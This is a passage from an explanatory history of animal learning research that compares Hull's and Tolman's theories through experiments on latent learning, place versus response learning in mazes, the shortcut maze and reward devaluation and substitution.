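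Hull's real example came from an experiment by H. M. Johnson with three dogs, two of them blind since their first days. The dogs learned to open a box by lifting a latch at one corner, and Johnson then turned the box in steps. When the door had reached the opposite corner, the sighted dog went straight to it after the seventh trial. The blind dogs were still going the long way round after more than 40 trials. Hull argued that the sighted dog had built up a better family of routes while moving around freely earlier in life. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because the sighted dog could also see the door.

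The derivation also has a gap, because s_G alone cannot select a direction. A rat that has often run to food in open space has run to it in every direction, and chewing presumably feels much the same whether the food lies north or south. Hull has to assume that the first successful runs select the routes that end at that spot, which is close to what Tolman meant by knowing where the food is.

Hull could also choose his numbers after seeing the results. In several experiments, rats had learned to run past a closed door, enter a dead end, and come back to find the door open and food behind it. The experimenters then left the door open all the time. In two of the experiments, the rats soon took the shorter path. In a third, by the psychologist Willard Valentine, they kept running into the dead end for a long time, though all finally stopped. Hull assigned the short path an advantage of 7 to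 6 in the two experiments and a disadvantage of 4 to 7 in Valentine's, reasoning that longer training would have changed the balance.

These numbers explain nothing by themselves, but they led to the prediction that sounding a buzzer just before the choice should weaken the long-path habit and release the short-path habit from inhibition, giving the short path a lead of 6 to 5. The effect should wear off within a few minutes. Tolman's theory gives no obvious reason to expect this.

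In the second part of the paper, Hull predicted that learning would make some errors more common at first. Once r_G becomes attached to the start of a maze, any blind alley that points towards the food is the beginning of a preferred route. Rats should enter these alleys more often for a while, then turn back sooner and sooner, and finally stop entering them. Tolman could make much the same prediction, since a rat with a rough idea of where the food is would also try the alleys that point towards it.

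The habit-family hierarchy does not appear in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). According to Gondra, Hull reserved that book for primary laws and thought he could derive the hierarchy from them. He meant to treat it properly in a later book but was short of time and in poor health. *Principles of Behavior* alone therefore makes Hull seem less interested in purpose than he was.

### Spence and the source of K

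Kenneth Spence used r_G to explain why a large reward makes a rat run faster. A bigger or tastier meal produces more vigorous eating, so the fragment of eating that becomes attached to the earlier parts of the maze is also more vigorous. This fragment excites the rat as it runs, so K depends on how strongly the cues around the rat evoke r_G. In this account, the rat learns incentive by Pavlovian conditioning, which explains how a meal at the end of the maze can affect its running at the beginning.

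Spence kept Hull's concepts but arranged them differently, as UTEP's *Kenneth Spence* notes. Where Hull multiplied drive by incentive, Spence added them:

E = H × (D + K)

Hull's equation gives a reaction potential of zero for a rat that is not hungry at all, however good the food. Spence's gives 0.44 for the same rat if its habit strength is 0.88 and K is 0.5, so a well-fed rat might still run for something it likes.

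### Looking for r_G

This account depends on a response that should be observable. In 1934 Hull could point to salivation, which Pavlov had studied thoroughly and which varies in amount and quality with what the animal is about to receive. Hull admitted that other fragmentary responses of this kind were hardly known, but he thought there were probably many, and that even a pattern of light might evoke some hidden but characteristic reaction.

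In the 1960s experimenters recorded salivation and licking in animals working for food or water. They found anticipatory responses, so r_G exists in that sense, but the timing was less favourable to Hull. If r_G helps to cause an action, it should come before the action. Gaylord Ellison and Jerzy Konorski trained dogs to press a panel several times during one signal. A second signal then came on, and food followed shortly afterwards. The dogs salivated little while pressing during the first signal, then salivated during the second without pressing. When Robert Rescorla and Richard Solomon reviewed the evidence in 1967, they found that neither salivation nor trained movements reliably came first. They suggested that both reflect some state of the brain.

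A Hullian could reply that salivation is only one fragment of eating, and the dogs may have been making some other small movement that nobody recorded. This is possible, but an experimenter could always have missed some movement.

A better reply is that r_G did not have to be visible. Hull treated habit and drive as intervening variables, in the same sense as Tolman. *Hull, Clark L* explains that such a theory should be judged by its predictions, whether or not its physiology is right. On this view, r_G is a useful assumption if it follows the ordinary laws of conditioning and predicts what rats do.

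In a 1930 footnote, Hull had considered how small a pure stimulus act could become and still serve as a stimulus. He thought it conceivable, "though hardly probable", that the movement might vanish completely and leave only a trace in the nervous system. The objection about salivation would then no longer count against Hull, but there would be no movement for the animal to feel. The trace would be an event in the brain that occurs before the food arrives, corresponds to that particular food, and guides the animal towards it. Tolman could have called this an expectancy without changing his theory.

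With r_G, Hull readily accepted that rats anticipate particular outcomes, since he had set out to explain this anticipation. He still denied that it needs any principle beyond conditioning. Adding r_G made his theory much more flexible, and Hullians soon used it to answer the latent-learning experiments. Hull's account still differed from Tolman's. In Hull's account, s_G produces a turn through a connection that practice has built, whereas Tolman's rat turns because of where the turn leads and what the rat wants. Some of the later devaluation experiments tested this difference, with results that r_G has trouble explaining.

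Later evidence supports one part of the mechanism. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, describe rats that learned two actions for two different outcomes in strict alternation, so that the first action and its outcome always came before the second action. After extinguishing both actions, the experimenters gave the rats the first outcome without requiring an action. The rats resumed the second action, even if the experimenters had made the first outcome less valuable. Food can therefore act as a plain stimulus that triggers a response, much as Hull supposed that s_G does. However, these rats were responding to food they had received, whereas s_G has to trigger the response before any food arrives.

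## Is reinforcement needed for learning? The latent-learning experiments

Hull could accept that rats anticipate food, but not that they learn a maze without reinforcement. Tolman had disliked the idea that reward builds connections since he first read it in Thorndike. In the autobiography that Ritchie reprints, Tolman accepts that motivation matters to learning. But he shares the old objection that reward comes too late to strengthen the right connections, and compares reward to pleasantness shot at the animal "as from a squirt gun". He regarded the latent-learning experiments, which Hugh Blodgett began at Berkeley, as the original crucial evidence for his view.

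### Food arrives late

In an experiment published in 1929, Blodgett ran three groups of hungry rats through a six-unit maze, one trial a day. The control group found food in the goal box every day, and its errors fell steadily. A second group found the box empty for six days, eating only in the home cages about two hours after each run, and then found food in the box on the seventh day. The third group first found food there on the third day.

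While the goal box stayed empty, the rats seemed to learn very little. Croake (1973), in *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento*, reports that on the seventh day the unfed group still entered as many blind alleys as on the first. Once the rats had found food, their errors fell steeply, and they were soon almost as accurate as the controls. Blodgett concluded that they had learned much of the maze during the unrewarded days, and called this latent learning.

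Tolman and Charles Honzik published a larger version in 1930, though Tolman later admitted that Honzik had done the work. Their maze had 14 T-shaped units. One group of rats always found food at the end and improved steadily. A second group never found food there; it improved a little but kept making many errors. A third group first found food on day 11. These rats performed like the unrewarded group through that day, because they reached the food only after finishing the run. On day 12, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, they did as well as the rats that had found food every day.

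Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* plots the rats' running times over 22 days. Errors are better evidence of learning, because a rat that has just discovered food may run faster without knowing the way any better.

### What one meal should teach

Hull's learning curve shows why the sudden drop was a problem for him. Suppose again that each reinforced trial closes a tenth of the gap between the present habit strength and the maximum. By day 12, a rat that has eaten in the maze every day has had 11 reinforced runs, and its habit strength is 0.69. A rat that first ate there on day 11 has had one, and its habit strength is 0.10. If food is the only reinforcer, the late-fed rats should perform on day 12 about as the always-fed rats did on day 2. Instead, they had caught up with the always-fed rats. As Postman explains, the usual inference is that much of the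 learning must have happened earlier, because one reward does not normally produce so large an improvement.

The inference assumes that the groups differed only in when they found food. In his Michigan State doctoral thesis, *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* (1957), Philip Jensen doubted that anyone could arrange this. He pointed out that the groups may also differ in drive and in familiarity with the maze. A control rat cannot have the same experience of unrewarded running without learning either this maze or another maze that interferes with learning this one.

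The results were awkward for Guthrie too, although he did not think reward was necessary for learning. Doors in Blodgett's maze stopped the rats from going back, so every rat left every choice point by the correct path, whether or not there was food at the end. Philip Jensen argues that Guthrie should therefore have expected fed and unfed rats to perform equally well, but they did not.

Croake lists six studies of this kind that found latent learning, including Blodgett's own, and two that did not, by Reynolds in 1945 and by Meehl and MacCorquodale in 1949. Blodgett had used a wet mash, and Croake suspects that the two studies failed because they used dry food. Reynolds's rats had also run in other mazes before, which might explain his result. Either explanation could be right, but both were proposed after the results were known.

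Other experimenters let rats explore an empty maze before any test, which allows a fairer control group. George Haney gave rats 72 hours of exploration over four nights, while control rats spent that time in a rectangular alley with no dead ends. Both groups then ran the maze for food once a day for 18 days. The explorers made about half as many errors as the controls at the start and continued to make fewer.

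John Seward used a simpler maze but a more demanding test. His rats explored a T-maze with two different end boxes for half an hour on each of three days. On the fourth day, after a few more minutes in the maze, he put each rat directly into one of the boxes, where it found food, and then moved it to the start. Most of the rats turned towards the box in which they had just eaten, although food had never followed that turn. Control rats that had not explored the maze chose at chance. MacCorquodale and Meehl later included this inference, that a turn leads to food if it leads to a box where food was found, in their version of expectancy theory.

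### Hunger, thirst and a Y-maze

In 1933 Hull trained rats to run down one arm of a maze when hungry and the other when thirsty. Both arms led to the same goal chamber, where the rats found the appropriate reward. They needed 25 training periods of eight days each to get 80 per cent of their first runs right. Robert Leeper repeated the experiment with separate end boxes for food and water. A rat that chose wrongly could enter the box and find the reward it did not want, whereas Hull had blocked its way. Leeper's rats reached about the same standard in a single eight-day period.

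Leeper thought his rats had learned what each arm led to. Hull replied that after the first few trials the rats were probably both hungry and thirsty, so either box rewarded them. Leeper denied this, citing his records. Both men had rewarded their rats throughout, so the comparison is evidence about what rats learn, not about whether they need reinforcement to learn it.

Spence, Hull's closest ally, and his colleague Lippitt then tried the experiment with rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty. Tolman thought theirs was probably the best demonstration of latent learning, and regretted that it came from Iowa rather than Berkeley. Spence and Lippitt put food at the end of the left arm of a Y-maze and water at the end of the right. The rats ate and drank their fill before each day's trials, but they still ran because the experimenters moved them to a cage with other rats after each run. Each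 rat made two runs a day to each side for seven days.

Spence and Lippitt then made some of the rats hungry and the others thirsty. On the first test trial, the hungry rats went left more often than right, and the thirsty rats did the opposite. During training, neither group had tended to prefer the side it now needed. Croake adds that any rat with a preference had to go against it, because the experimenters made rats that favoured the food side thirsty and rats that favoured the water side hungry.

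The next day they reversed the rats' needs, but the rats did not switch sides. This is weaker evidence against expectancies than it looks, because each rat had already been to one side when it badly wanted what was there. Meehl and MacCorquodale gave sated rats 40 trials in a maze whose arms ended in different turns, and these rats did switch.

Spence and Lippitt got a very different result with thirsty rats. For 12 days, one arm of the Y-maze always led to water. The other led to food for half the rats and to an empty box for the rest. The experimenters then let the rats drink their fill and made them hungry. The rats kept going to the water. Those that had repeatedly found food in the other arm were no quicker to switch to it than those that had found the box empty.

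Hull's theory easily explains this result. Twelve days of drinking had built a strong habit of turning towards the water, and hunger energises every habit. Tolman could say that strong thirst had narrowed the rats' maps, but he then had to admit that a rat can run up to food day after day and learn nothing useful about where the food is. Spence and Lippitt concluded that latent learning occurs in fully sated rats but not in rats that are looking for something else.

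Kendler trained rats that were both hungry and thirsty. When he later left them with only one of the two needs, they chose the side that had satisfied it. He could explain this without expectancies by assuming that a turn becomes connected only to sensations from the need it reduces.

### Looking for a hidden reward

Being removed from a maze may reward a rat even if it finds no food there. If so, removal could reinforce the turns that led to the end, especially those nearest it. The later meal in the home cage is less likely to have reinforced the turns directly, because Blodgett's rats waited two hours for it, and Postman reports that Hull's followers put the limit for direct reinforcement in rats at a delay of about 30 seconds. But the experimenter's hand, or the return to the cage, might have become rewarding through its association with food.

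Claude Buxton tried to rule this out. He let rats explore a 12-unit maze for three nights, but put them in and took them out at many different points, so that leaving the maze had no special connection with the goal box. He then let each rat eat a little in the goal box before placing it at the start of the maze. Rats that had explored still found their way better than rats that had not.

The hidden-reward explanation also doesn't easily account for the sated rats in the Y-maze. They went back to the same kind of cage whichever arm they took, so release from the maze would have strengthened both turns equally. Release cannot by itself explain why those that were later hungry went left and those that were later thirsty went right.

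Perhaps the rats were satisfying their curiosity instead. Leeper pointed out that this would reinforce exploring, but it would not prepare a rat to run straight to the goal with few errors as soon as food appeared.

### Small habits and large incentives

Meehl and MacCorquodale looked for a source of reinforcement in the maze itself, such as the escape from a confined space when a rat backs out of a blind alley. They let hungry rats explore a copy of Blodgett's maze for two days without food or water. When the rats then ran from the entrance to the goal box, they already tended to avoid the blind alleys. Errors can therefore fall before any food appears, as they also did slightly among Tolman and Honzik's unfed rats.

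On this account, unrewarded running leaves the correct turn with a slightly stronger habit than the wrong one. Finding food then increases the rat's motivation in the maze, which multiplies both habits and so widens the gap between the resulting reaction potentials. Suppose, for illustration, that the correct turn has a habit strength of 0.3 and the wrong turn 0.2. Multiplying each by a drive of 1 and an incentive motivation, K, of only 0.1 gives reaction potentials of 0.03 and 0.02, which are so close that random fluctuation will often put the wrong turn ahead. If food raises K to 0.8, they become 0.24 and 0.16, and errors drop at once although the habits have barely changed.

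But a small difference in habit should not allow the late-fed rats to catch up with rats that have eaten 11 meals in the maze. Hull's revised theory could still explain their catching up. In the 1949 version, habit strength depends on the number of reinforced trials, not the size of the reward, so a very small reward on every run builds the same habits as a full meal. K stays low until the food appears, then rises, and the rat begins to use habits it already has. Croake credits the latent-learning studies with leading Hull to add K, though Crespi's experiments on changes of reward also led him in that direction.

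This explains Blodgett's curves well, but anyone who accepts it concedes a good deal to Tolman. Food now affects whether the rat uses what it has learned, and the learning itself needs only some minor relief that the experimenter may not have noticed. Almost every run brings some such relief, so it is hard to imagine a maze experiment that could show learning without reinforcement.

Philip Jensen tested whether blind alleys alone could produce the effect. He favoured the theory that a rat tires of the stimuli in a blind alley and starts to avoid them, without needing reinforcement or a map. In his first experiment, with 21 rats, one group explored a six-unit maze for six hours over two days while a control group stayed in a smaller practice maze. The explorers then did better than the controls when running for food.

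When Jensen repeated the procedure with the blinds closed off during exploration, the advantage disappeared. This fits his theory, but Tolman could expect the same result, because a rat that has never seen the blinds has had no chance to learn that they are dead ends. Jensen's remaining experiment, which is harder for Tolman to explain, used a maze of connected hexagons with no blinds and many routes to any point. Exploring it gave rats no measurable advantage when food appeared, although rats with a good map should have been able to find a short way through. Still, finding no difference in one unusual maze is not strong evidence that the rats had no map.

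### Could r_G do the work?

Seward's rats ate in an end box and then turned towards it from the starting point. A Hullian can explain this with r_G, the fragment of eating that occurs before the rat reaches the goal. Eating attaches r_G to the look and feel of the box. If the arm beside the box is similar enough, r_G occurs when the rat faces the arm, and the sensations r_G produces help to start the approach.

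On this account, the rat's performance should depend heavily on how similar the arm and the box are. Seward's results offer some support. His rats fell to chance when he exchanged the end boxes or covered the alleys with cloth, which suggests that they needed cues from both the maze and the room. But Tolman could also expect this result, because a rat must be able to tell where it is before it can use a map.

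Explaining the sated rats in the Y-maze takes more assumptions. The account has to assume that the sight of food evoked faint eating movements even though the rats had no reason to eat, and that the small reward of leaving the maze attached the resulting sensations to the left turn. When the rats later became hungry, hunger would bring back the movements, and the movements would bring on the turn. The same account can explain why thirsty rats learned nothing about the food, if food does not evoke eating movements in a rat that is looking for water. It can therefore explain both of Spence and Lippitt's results, whereas Tolman's theory needs additional assumptions to do so. But it depends entirely on eating movements in rats that were not eating, and the maze experiments gave no direct evidence of them.

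Seward tried to derive latent learning within Hull's system and found that he had to give up Hull's postulate that successive reinforcements add up to a stronger habit. According to Postman, Seward instead assumed that a connection forms completely in one trial, without reinforcement, whenever a stimulus and a response occur together. This assumption keeps the S-R connection but explains its formation much as Guthrie did.

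In an experiment by Tolman and Henry Gleitman, rats visited each end of a T-maze nine times and found food at both. The experimenters then took the end boxes to another room, fed each rat in one and shocked it in the other. Two hours later, back in the maze, 22 of 25 rats turned away from the side with the shock box. This shows that a rat can change its choice because of something that happened in one of the end boxes, without having made the turn again. To explain this, an S-R theorist needs a response that stands in for the box before the rat can see it. The experiment does not show that rats can learn without reward, because they were rewarded throughout training.

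### Thistlethwaite's review

In 1951 Donald Thistlethwaite reviewed these studies in *Psychological Bulletin*, citing 76 references. He sorted them into four types, which later reviewers kept.

| Type | Training | Test | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Rats run through a maze with little or no reward | Food appears at the end | Croake: 6 positive, 2 negative |
| II | Rats explore an empty maze freely | Food appears | Croake: 9 positive, 2 negative |
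| III | Sated rats run through a maze that contains food or water | The rats are now hungry or thirsty | Mixed, with several clear successes |
| IV | Hungry or thirsty rats run through a maze that contains something they do not need | The rats now need it | Contradictory |

These counts make the evidence look tidier than it is. Croake counts as Type II successes a study by Karn and Porter whose differences were not statistically significant and an experiment by Tolman and Gleitman in which the rats found food during training. Thistlethwaite was not a neutral judge, since Philip Jensen lists him with Tolman among the cognitive theorists. Even so, studies in which rats became familiar with a maze before finding food in it mostly agreed with one another. Most of the disagreement was among studies in which food or water was present during training but the rats did not want it.

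Latent learning seems to have been easiest to detect when rats were sated during training rather than in strong need of something else. It also helped if they could tell the end boxes apart. Denny and Davis did not find latent learning with boxes that differed in colour and slightly in size, whereas most of the successful exploration studies used boxes that rats could distinguish by touch as well as sight. Social motives may also have interfered. Irving Maltzman put a companion rat beyond each end box, so his sated rats had to push past the food or water to reach it, and they later failed to find the right side when hungry or thirsty. Kendler had also failed with sated rats, but he used only 12. Tolman's theory did not specify how much a sated rat would notice, so it could accommodate these failures but had not predicted them.

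### The textbook version

Introductory textbooks usually give a simpler account of the latent-learning experiments. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (2006), Robert Jensen examined 48 of these textbooks, published between 1948 and 2004. He found that they continued to present the experiments as unequivocal proof that learning does not require reinforcement, and to claim that behavioural theories could not explain the results. Many treated Tolman's cognitive map as the only possible explanation. Jensen also objected to their description of Skinner as an S-R theorist who thought reinforcement was necessary for learning.

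Jensen is right that the experiments did not refute behaviourism. They did damage Hull's 1943 theory, because habits built up by food cannot appear overnight. Hull's later theory could explain the same curves, and Guthrie had never held that learning needed reward. Abramson (2013), in *Problems of Teaching the Behaviorist Perspective in the Cognitive Revolution*, similarly complains that introductory textbooks present only the most extreme behaviourist positions and leave out the neobehaviourists, the generation of Hull and Tolman. Tolman did not think he had refuted behaviourism, and wrote in his 1952 autobiography that "today we are practically all behaviorists".

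## Do rats learn places or turns?

A rat that learns a maze without food may still have learned only a series of turns. In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish described a maze that could test whether a rat learns which way to turn or where the food is. For about ten years, psychologists in many laboratories used versions of it to argue over which kind of learning comes more naturally to rats.

### A maze shaped like a plus

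The plus-maze has four arms that meet in the middle. In the usual arrangement, a rat starts from the north or south arm and looks for food in the east or west arm.

| Task | Start | Food | What works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place task | North on some trials, south on others | Always west | Going to the same place |
| Response task | North on some trials, south on others | West after a north start, east after a south start | Always turning right |
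| Dual-solution task | Always north | Always west | Either |

In the dual-solution task, rats that learn a turn and rats that learn a place behave identically during training, so the experimenter adds a probe trial from the south arm. A rat that has learned to turn right enters the east arm, while a rat that has learned where the food is turns left into the west arm.

Tolman and his co-authors compared the first two tasks. *An Application of Geometric Principles to the Place-Versus-Response Issue* (Williams, 1974) reports that every rat in the place group reached the standard for learning within eight trials, but only three rats in the response group reached it. The experimenters concluded that rats can learn both places and turns, but that heading for a place is simpler and more primitive.

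This result counted against a simple version of Hull's theory. A Hullian can explain success in the place task with two habits, turning right when the rat sees the view from the north arm and left when it sees the view from the south. But the response task needs only one habit, so rats should have learned it more easily.

Two years later Blodgett and his colleague McCutchan got the opposite result with the first dual-solution task. Their rats could see almost nothing outside the maze except a reflecting disc ten inches across. In the test, the experimenters moved the disc to the other side of the room. Rats using it to find the food should have gone to the opposite arm, but most of the rats made their usual turn.

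Goodman points out that a rat running towards the single disc in this test may have learned only to approach it, which is itself a stimulus-response connection. Later experimenters therefore placed several fixed objects around the maze and moved the rat's starting point instead.

### Landmarks, practice and stress

Tolman's rats had more cues to their location than Blodgett and McCutchan's. They could use the position of their home cages, which Williams describes as a very powerful cue, while Blodgett and McCutchan's rats had only the disc. Later experiments mostly supported the idea that such cues matter, with place learning faster in rooms full of visible objects and response learning faster in bare ones. Adding landmarks can slow learning in the response task, perhaps because a rat that remembers where it last ate goes back there after the experimenter has moved the food.

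The amount and spacing of training also matter. In the dual-solution task, most rats go to the old place after a little training and make the old turn after a lot. Goodman reports that rats learn places faster when trials are 30 seconds apart than when they are 15 to 30 minutes apart, and learn turns faster with the longer gap.

Rats rely more on turns when they are stressed by restraint, the smell of a predator or a tone they have learned to associate with shock. Injections of stress hormones have the same effect. Drugs that make rats anxious also slow place learning, so stress may favour turns partly by making places harder to learn. Stress may also explain why rats swimming through a flooded plus-maze to a hidden platform sometimes rely on turns at first and places later, an exception to the usual effect of practice.

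Tolman's 1948 list of conditions that produce narrow maps included few landmarks, long practice and strong emotion. Hull's theory explains the effect of practice at least as well, since habits strengthen with each reinforced trial. It does not explain as easily why a rat that has only a weak turning habit can already return to the right place from a new starting point.

In 1957 the psychologist Frank Restle argued that the question was badly posed. In his theory, rats learn faster when a larger proportion of the available cues are relevant, meaning that they reliably go with the correct choice. Sights and smells outside the maze are relevant in the place task, and the feel of the turn is relevant in the response task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a furnished room provides eight cues and the rat's own movements provide two. Then eight cues in ten are relevant in the place task and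 two in ten in the response task, so the place task is easier. If a bare room provides only one cue, the proportions become one in three and two in three, and the response task is easier.

Restle concluded that rats use all relevant cues and are not by nature either place learners or response learners. He thought that further experiments to decide between the two "would be fruitless". About a decade later, a comment on his review noted that few such experiments had appeared.

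His account explains why laboratories got different results, but it doesn't settle whether a cue such as a window triggers a movement, as Hull thought, or helps the rat work out where it is in relation to the food, as Tolman thought.

### The shortcut maze

Tolman and colleagues tested more directly whether rats know where food is. They trained 56 rats to run across a round table and through a walled alley, then left, right and right again to a food box, planning to block this path and see whether any rats would take the direct path to the food instead. The only light in the room was a 5-watt lamp just behind the box.

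After each rat had made only five complete runs, the experimenters blocked the alley and attached 18 new paths radiating from the table. The rats explored for about three and a half minutes on average before running to the end of a path. Of the 53 that chose one of the twelve longest paths, 19 (36 per cent) took path 6, which ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. Only 9 per cent took either of the two paths closest to the blocked alley.

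If the rats had chosen among the twelve paths at random, only four or five would have taken path 6. Tolman and colleagues argued that the rats that took it were not simply running towards the lamp. They pointed out that the rats had faced the lamp head-on during the last part of the trained route, but saw it at an angle of 50 degrees from path 6. If the rats were approaching the lamp despite this angle, they should also have chosen paths 5 and 7, where the angles were 40 and 60 degrees, but only five rats took either path.

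This reply also creates a problem for Tolman. Kim (2022), in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, recalls Gentry, Brown and Kaplan's objection that rats with a map should have chosen paths 5 and 7 fairly often, because these also led almost to the food. A scent on one of the new paths could also have influenced later rats. The experimenters turned the table between rats so that none could follow another's tracks, but they had nailed the new paths in place.

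Other experimenters could not reproduce the result in rats. In 1947 Gentry, Brown and Kaplan used the same maze and procedure but made all the new paths the same length. Gentry, Brown and Lee then trained 80 rats in a maze with eight choice points until the rats made only about one error every three runs, so poor learning could not easily explain a failure to take the shortcut.

| Experiment | Took the most direct path | Took one of the two paths nearest the blocked route |
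|---|---|---|
| Tolman and colleagues, 1946 | 36% | 9% |
| Gentry, Brown and Kaplan, 1947 | 0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with nine more training trials | 0% | 30% |
| Gentry, Brown and Lee, 1948 | 5% | 52.5% |

Tolman and colleagues had expected more training to produce more shortcuts, and the third row counts against this. In 1958 Birch and Korn also failed to reproduce the result, this time with some of the paths shortened as in the original. They counted every path a rat entered, as well as its final choice. Rats entered the four paths around the blocked alley in more than half of the entries counted.

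The evidence on the lamp is mixed. Gentry and his colleagues moved it in one test and used a much brighter one in another, but their rats still preferred the paths near the alley. Birch and Korn's rats responded more to the lamp after 20 extra training trials. When the experimenters moved the lamp to the left side of the room, every rat that made a final choice took a path to the left of the alley.

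In 2018 Wilson and Wilson tested people in a virtual copy of the maze, with 20 people in each condition. When a light marked the goal, path 6 was the most popular choice, although only four people took it. When the lighting was even, only one person took path 6, while seven took one of the two paths nearest the trained route. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that people were approaching the light.

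In 1967 Young and his colleagues found another way to produce something like Tolman's result. They lit the maze from inside and kept the rats from seeing out. The rats still preferred paths on the side where the food had been, but the trained route had more right turns than left. When the experimenters added a left turn to make the numbers equal, the preference disappeared.

A light near the food therefore explains the 1946 result more simply than a map does. It doesn't explain everything, since other rats had the same light and didn't take the shortcut, and the lamp was slightly closer to path 5 than to path 6. Kim does not conclude that animals lack maps. He cites a 2020 study in which bats flew straight home by new routes, though he adds that they might have used a landmark nobody noticed.

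### Both kinds of learning in one rat

In 1996 Mark Packard and James McGaugh returned to the dual-solution task to find out which parts of the brain support each kind of learning. They focused on the hippocampus, which is important for spatial memory, and the dorsal striatum, which lies deeper in the forebrain and helps to select movements.

*Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain* describes Packard and McGaugh's procedure. For seven days of training, the rats always started in the same arm and found food in the same place. The researchers then injected some rats with lidocaine, an anaesthetic that briefly stops the surrounding brain tissue from working, and others with an inactive solution. In the probe that followed, each rat started from the opposite arm. The researchers trained the rats for another week and gave a second probe on day 16.

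| Injection before the probe | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive solution | Mostly the old place | Mostly the old turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference for the old place | Mostly the old turn |
| Lidocaine in the dorsal striatum | Mostly the old place | Mostly the old place |

The last result is the most informative. After two weeks of training, rats normally made the old turn, but when lidocaine inactivated the dorsal striatum, they went to the old place instead. They cannot have learned where the food was from the lidocaine, so they must have already known it when they were making the turn. Practice had added the turn as a second way of solving the maze without erasing what the rats knew about the place.

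On day 8, rats without a working hippocampus did not go to the old place, but they did not yet have a strong tendency to repeat the old turn either. This suggests that rats learn the place quickly and the turn more slowly. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* replots data in which rats that received the inactive solution shifted over training from going to the place to making the turn.

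Experimenters can also find both kinds of learning without using drugs. In *Place versus response learning revisited* (2005), Gibson and Shettleworth trained rats on a maze with arms radiating from a centre, where both the place and the turn led to food. They then rearranged the maze to test each separately. Well-trained rats showed strong learning of both.

### Places without expectancies and turns without habits

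Tolman's theory and Hull's could each explain both place learning and response learning. The sight of a landmark may simply trigger an approach, and a rat may choose a turn because it knows what the turn leads to, as Tolman and Gleitman's shocked rats apparently did.

The probe from the opposite arm shows whether a rat goes to the old place or makes the old turn, but not whether it does so because it wants the food. Some experimenters have therefore added outcome devaluation.

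Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor (2018), in *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus‐maze*, combined the two tests. They trained 24 rats on a dual-solution task with chocolate-flavoured pellets. Before one probe, each rat could eat as many pellets as it liked for an hour. Before another, it ate its ordinary food instead, so it was about as full but still wanted the pellets. There was no food in the maze during either probe.

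When the rats still wanted the pellets, 14 went to the old place and 10 made the old turn. When they had just eaten their fill of pellets, 6 went to the old place and 18 made the old turn. Kosaki and colleagues concluded that going to the old place depended on wanting the food, while making the old turn did not.

The rats might instead have been avoiding a place associated with food they no longer wanted. Kosaki and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because the rats did not take significantly longer to choose. In a second experiment, however, normal rats in a room with more conspicuous landmarks kept choosing the old place after eating the pellets, but took longer to get there. Kosaki and colleagues suggest that these rats had barely learned the turn and so had no other strategy to use. This explanation fits both experiments, but it means that losing interest in the food can change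 either a rat's choice or its speed.

The second experiment also included 12 rats with damage to the hippocampus. They mostly made the old turn, whether or not they had just eaten the pellets, and did not slow down. This is better evidence that the turn was a habit, because in other studies rats with similar damage could still adjust their lever pressing when food lost its value.

A response can also start out goal-directed and become a habit with training. Sage and Knowlton trained rats to enter whichever arms of an eight-arm maze had a light on. Devaluing the food made the rats slower to choose early in training, but not after long training. The task required the same response to the same kind of cue throughout, so the term "response learning" fits both the early goal-directed behavior and the later habit.

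In *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* (2012), Khamassi and Humphries argue that whether an animal chooses by place or by turn is independent of whether it predicts the outcome. In their view, an animal can choose either a place or a turn by working out what it leads to, and can also choose either from stored tendencies that don't depend on the food's current value.

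De Leonibus and her colleagues trained mice in a dual-solution maze until most relied on the turn. After the experimenters paired the food with illness, the mice still made the turn from their usual starting arm, but fewer made it from the opposite arm. The turn therefore seemed to depend on the food's value only when the mice started from the opposite arm.

Kosaki and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. The mice continued their maze training while the food was becoming unpleasant, so they encountered it several times at the end of the maze. These encounters could have directly weakened their tendency to make the turn, leaving it strong enough to occur from the familiar arm but not from the unfamiliar one. Other mice, trained for 61 days with 15 trials a day, kept making the turn from both arms after the food had lost its value.

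## Do animals notice when the reward changes?

The devaluation tests in the plus-maze kept the food the same and changed how much the animal wanted it. In earlier, simpler tests, experimenters let an animal work for one food and then replaced it with another. A rat with only S-R connections has learned nothing about the food itself, so the new food should affect it only as a stronger or weaker reinforcer. A rat that expects a certain food may also react to the difference between that food and the new one.

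### Sunflower seeds and lettuce

In 1928 M. H. Elliott, at Berkeley, trained two groups of rats in a maze. One group's reward was bran mash, which rats like very much, and the other's was sunflower seeds. The rats that ran for mash were faster. According to a textbook by Ormrod (2008), Elliott switched them to seeds on the tenth day, and they slowed down once they discovered the change. Dachowski and Brazier, in *Consummatory Incentive Contrast*, report that the switched rats made more errors and ran more slowly than the rats that had eaten seeds from the start.

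Sunflower seeds were enough to keep rats running, since the other group had received only seeds. Under Hull's 1943 theory, the rats switched from mash to seeds should have had stronger habits because they had trained with a better reward, yet they performed worse. Tolman's explanation was that they had expected mash. Some of their extra errors may have come from searching the blind alleys for it, but an error count cannot confirm this.

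Otto Tinklepaugh, also at Berkeley, published a more vivid demonstration with monkeys in the same year. While the monkey watched, he put a piece of banana under one of two cups. He then hid the cups behind a board before letting the monkey choose. Usually it went straight to the correct cup and ate the banana. On some trials, Tinklepaugh secretly replaced the banana with lettuce during the delay. The monkey lifted the correct cup, reached for the food and stopped. It looked in and around the cup and behind the board, and sometimes it shrieked at the people in the room. Often it walked away and left the lettuce on the floor. When the same monkeys had seen him put lettuce under the cup, they ate it.

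Tinklepaugh's evidence is mostly a description of what a few animals did, but the monkeys ate lettuce on other trials, which is a good control because it shows that they were reacting to the substitution and did not simply dislike lettuce. Still, a monkey that had just seen the banana needed only to remember it, so the experiment does not show that past rewards had taught the monkey what lifting the cup would produce. A monkey that vaguely expected something better than lettuce might also have refused it, although the searching suggests that the monkey was looking for something in particular.

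### Crespi's pellets

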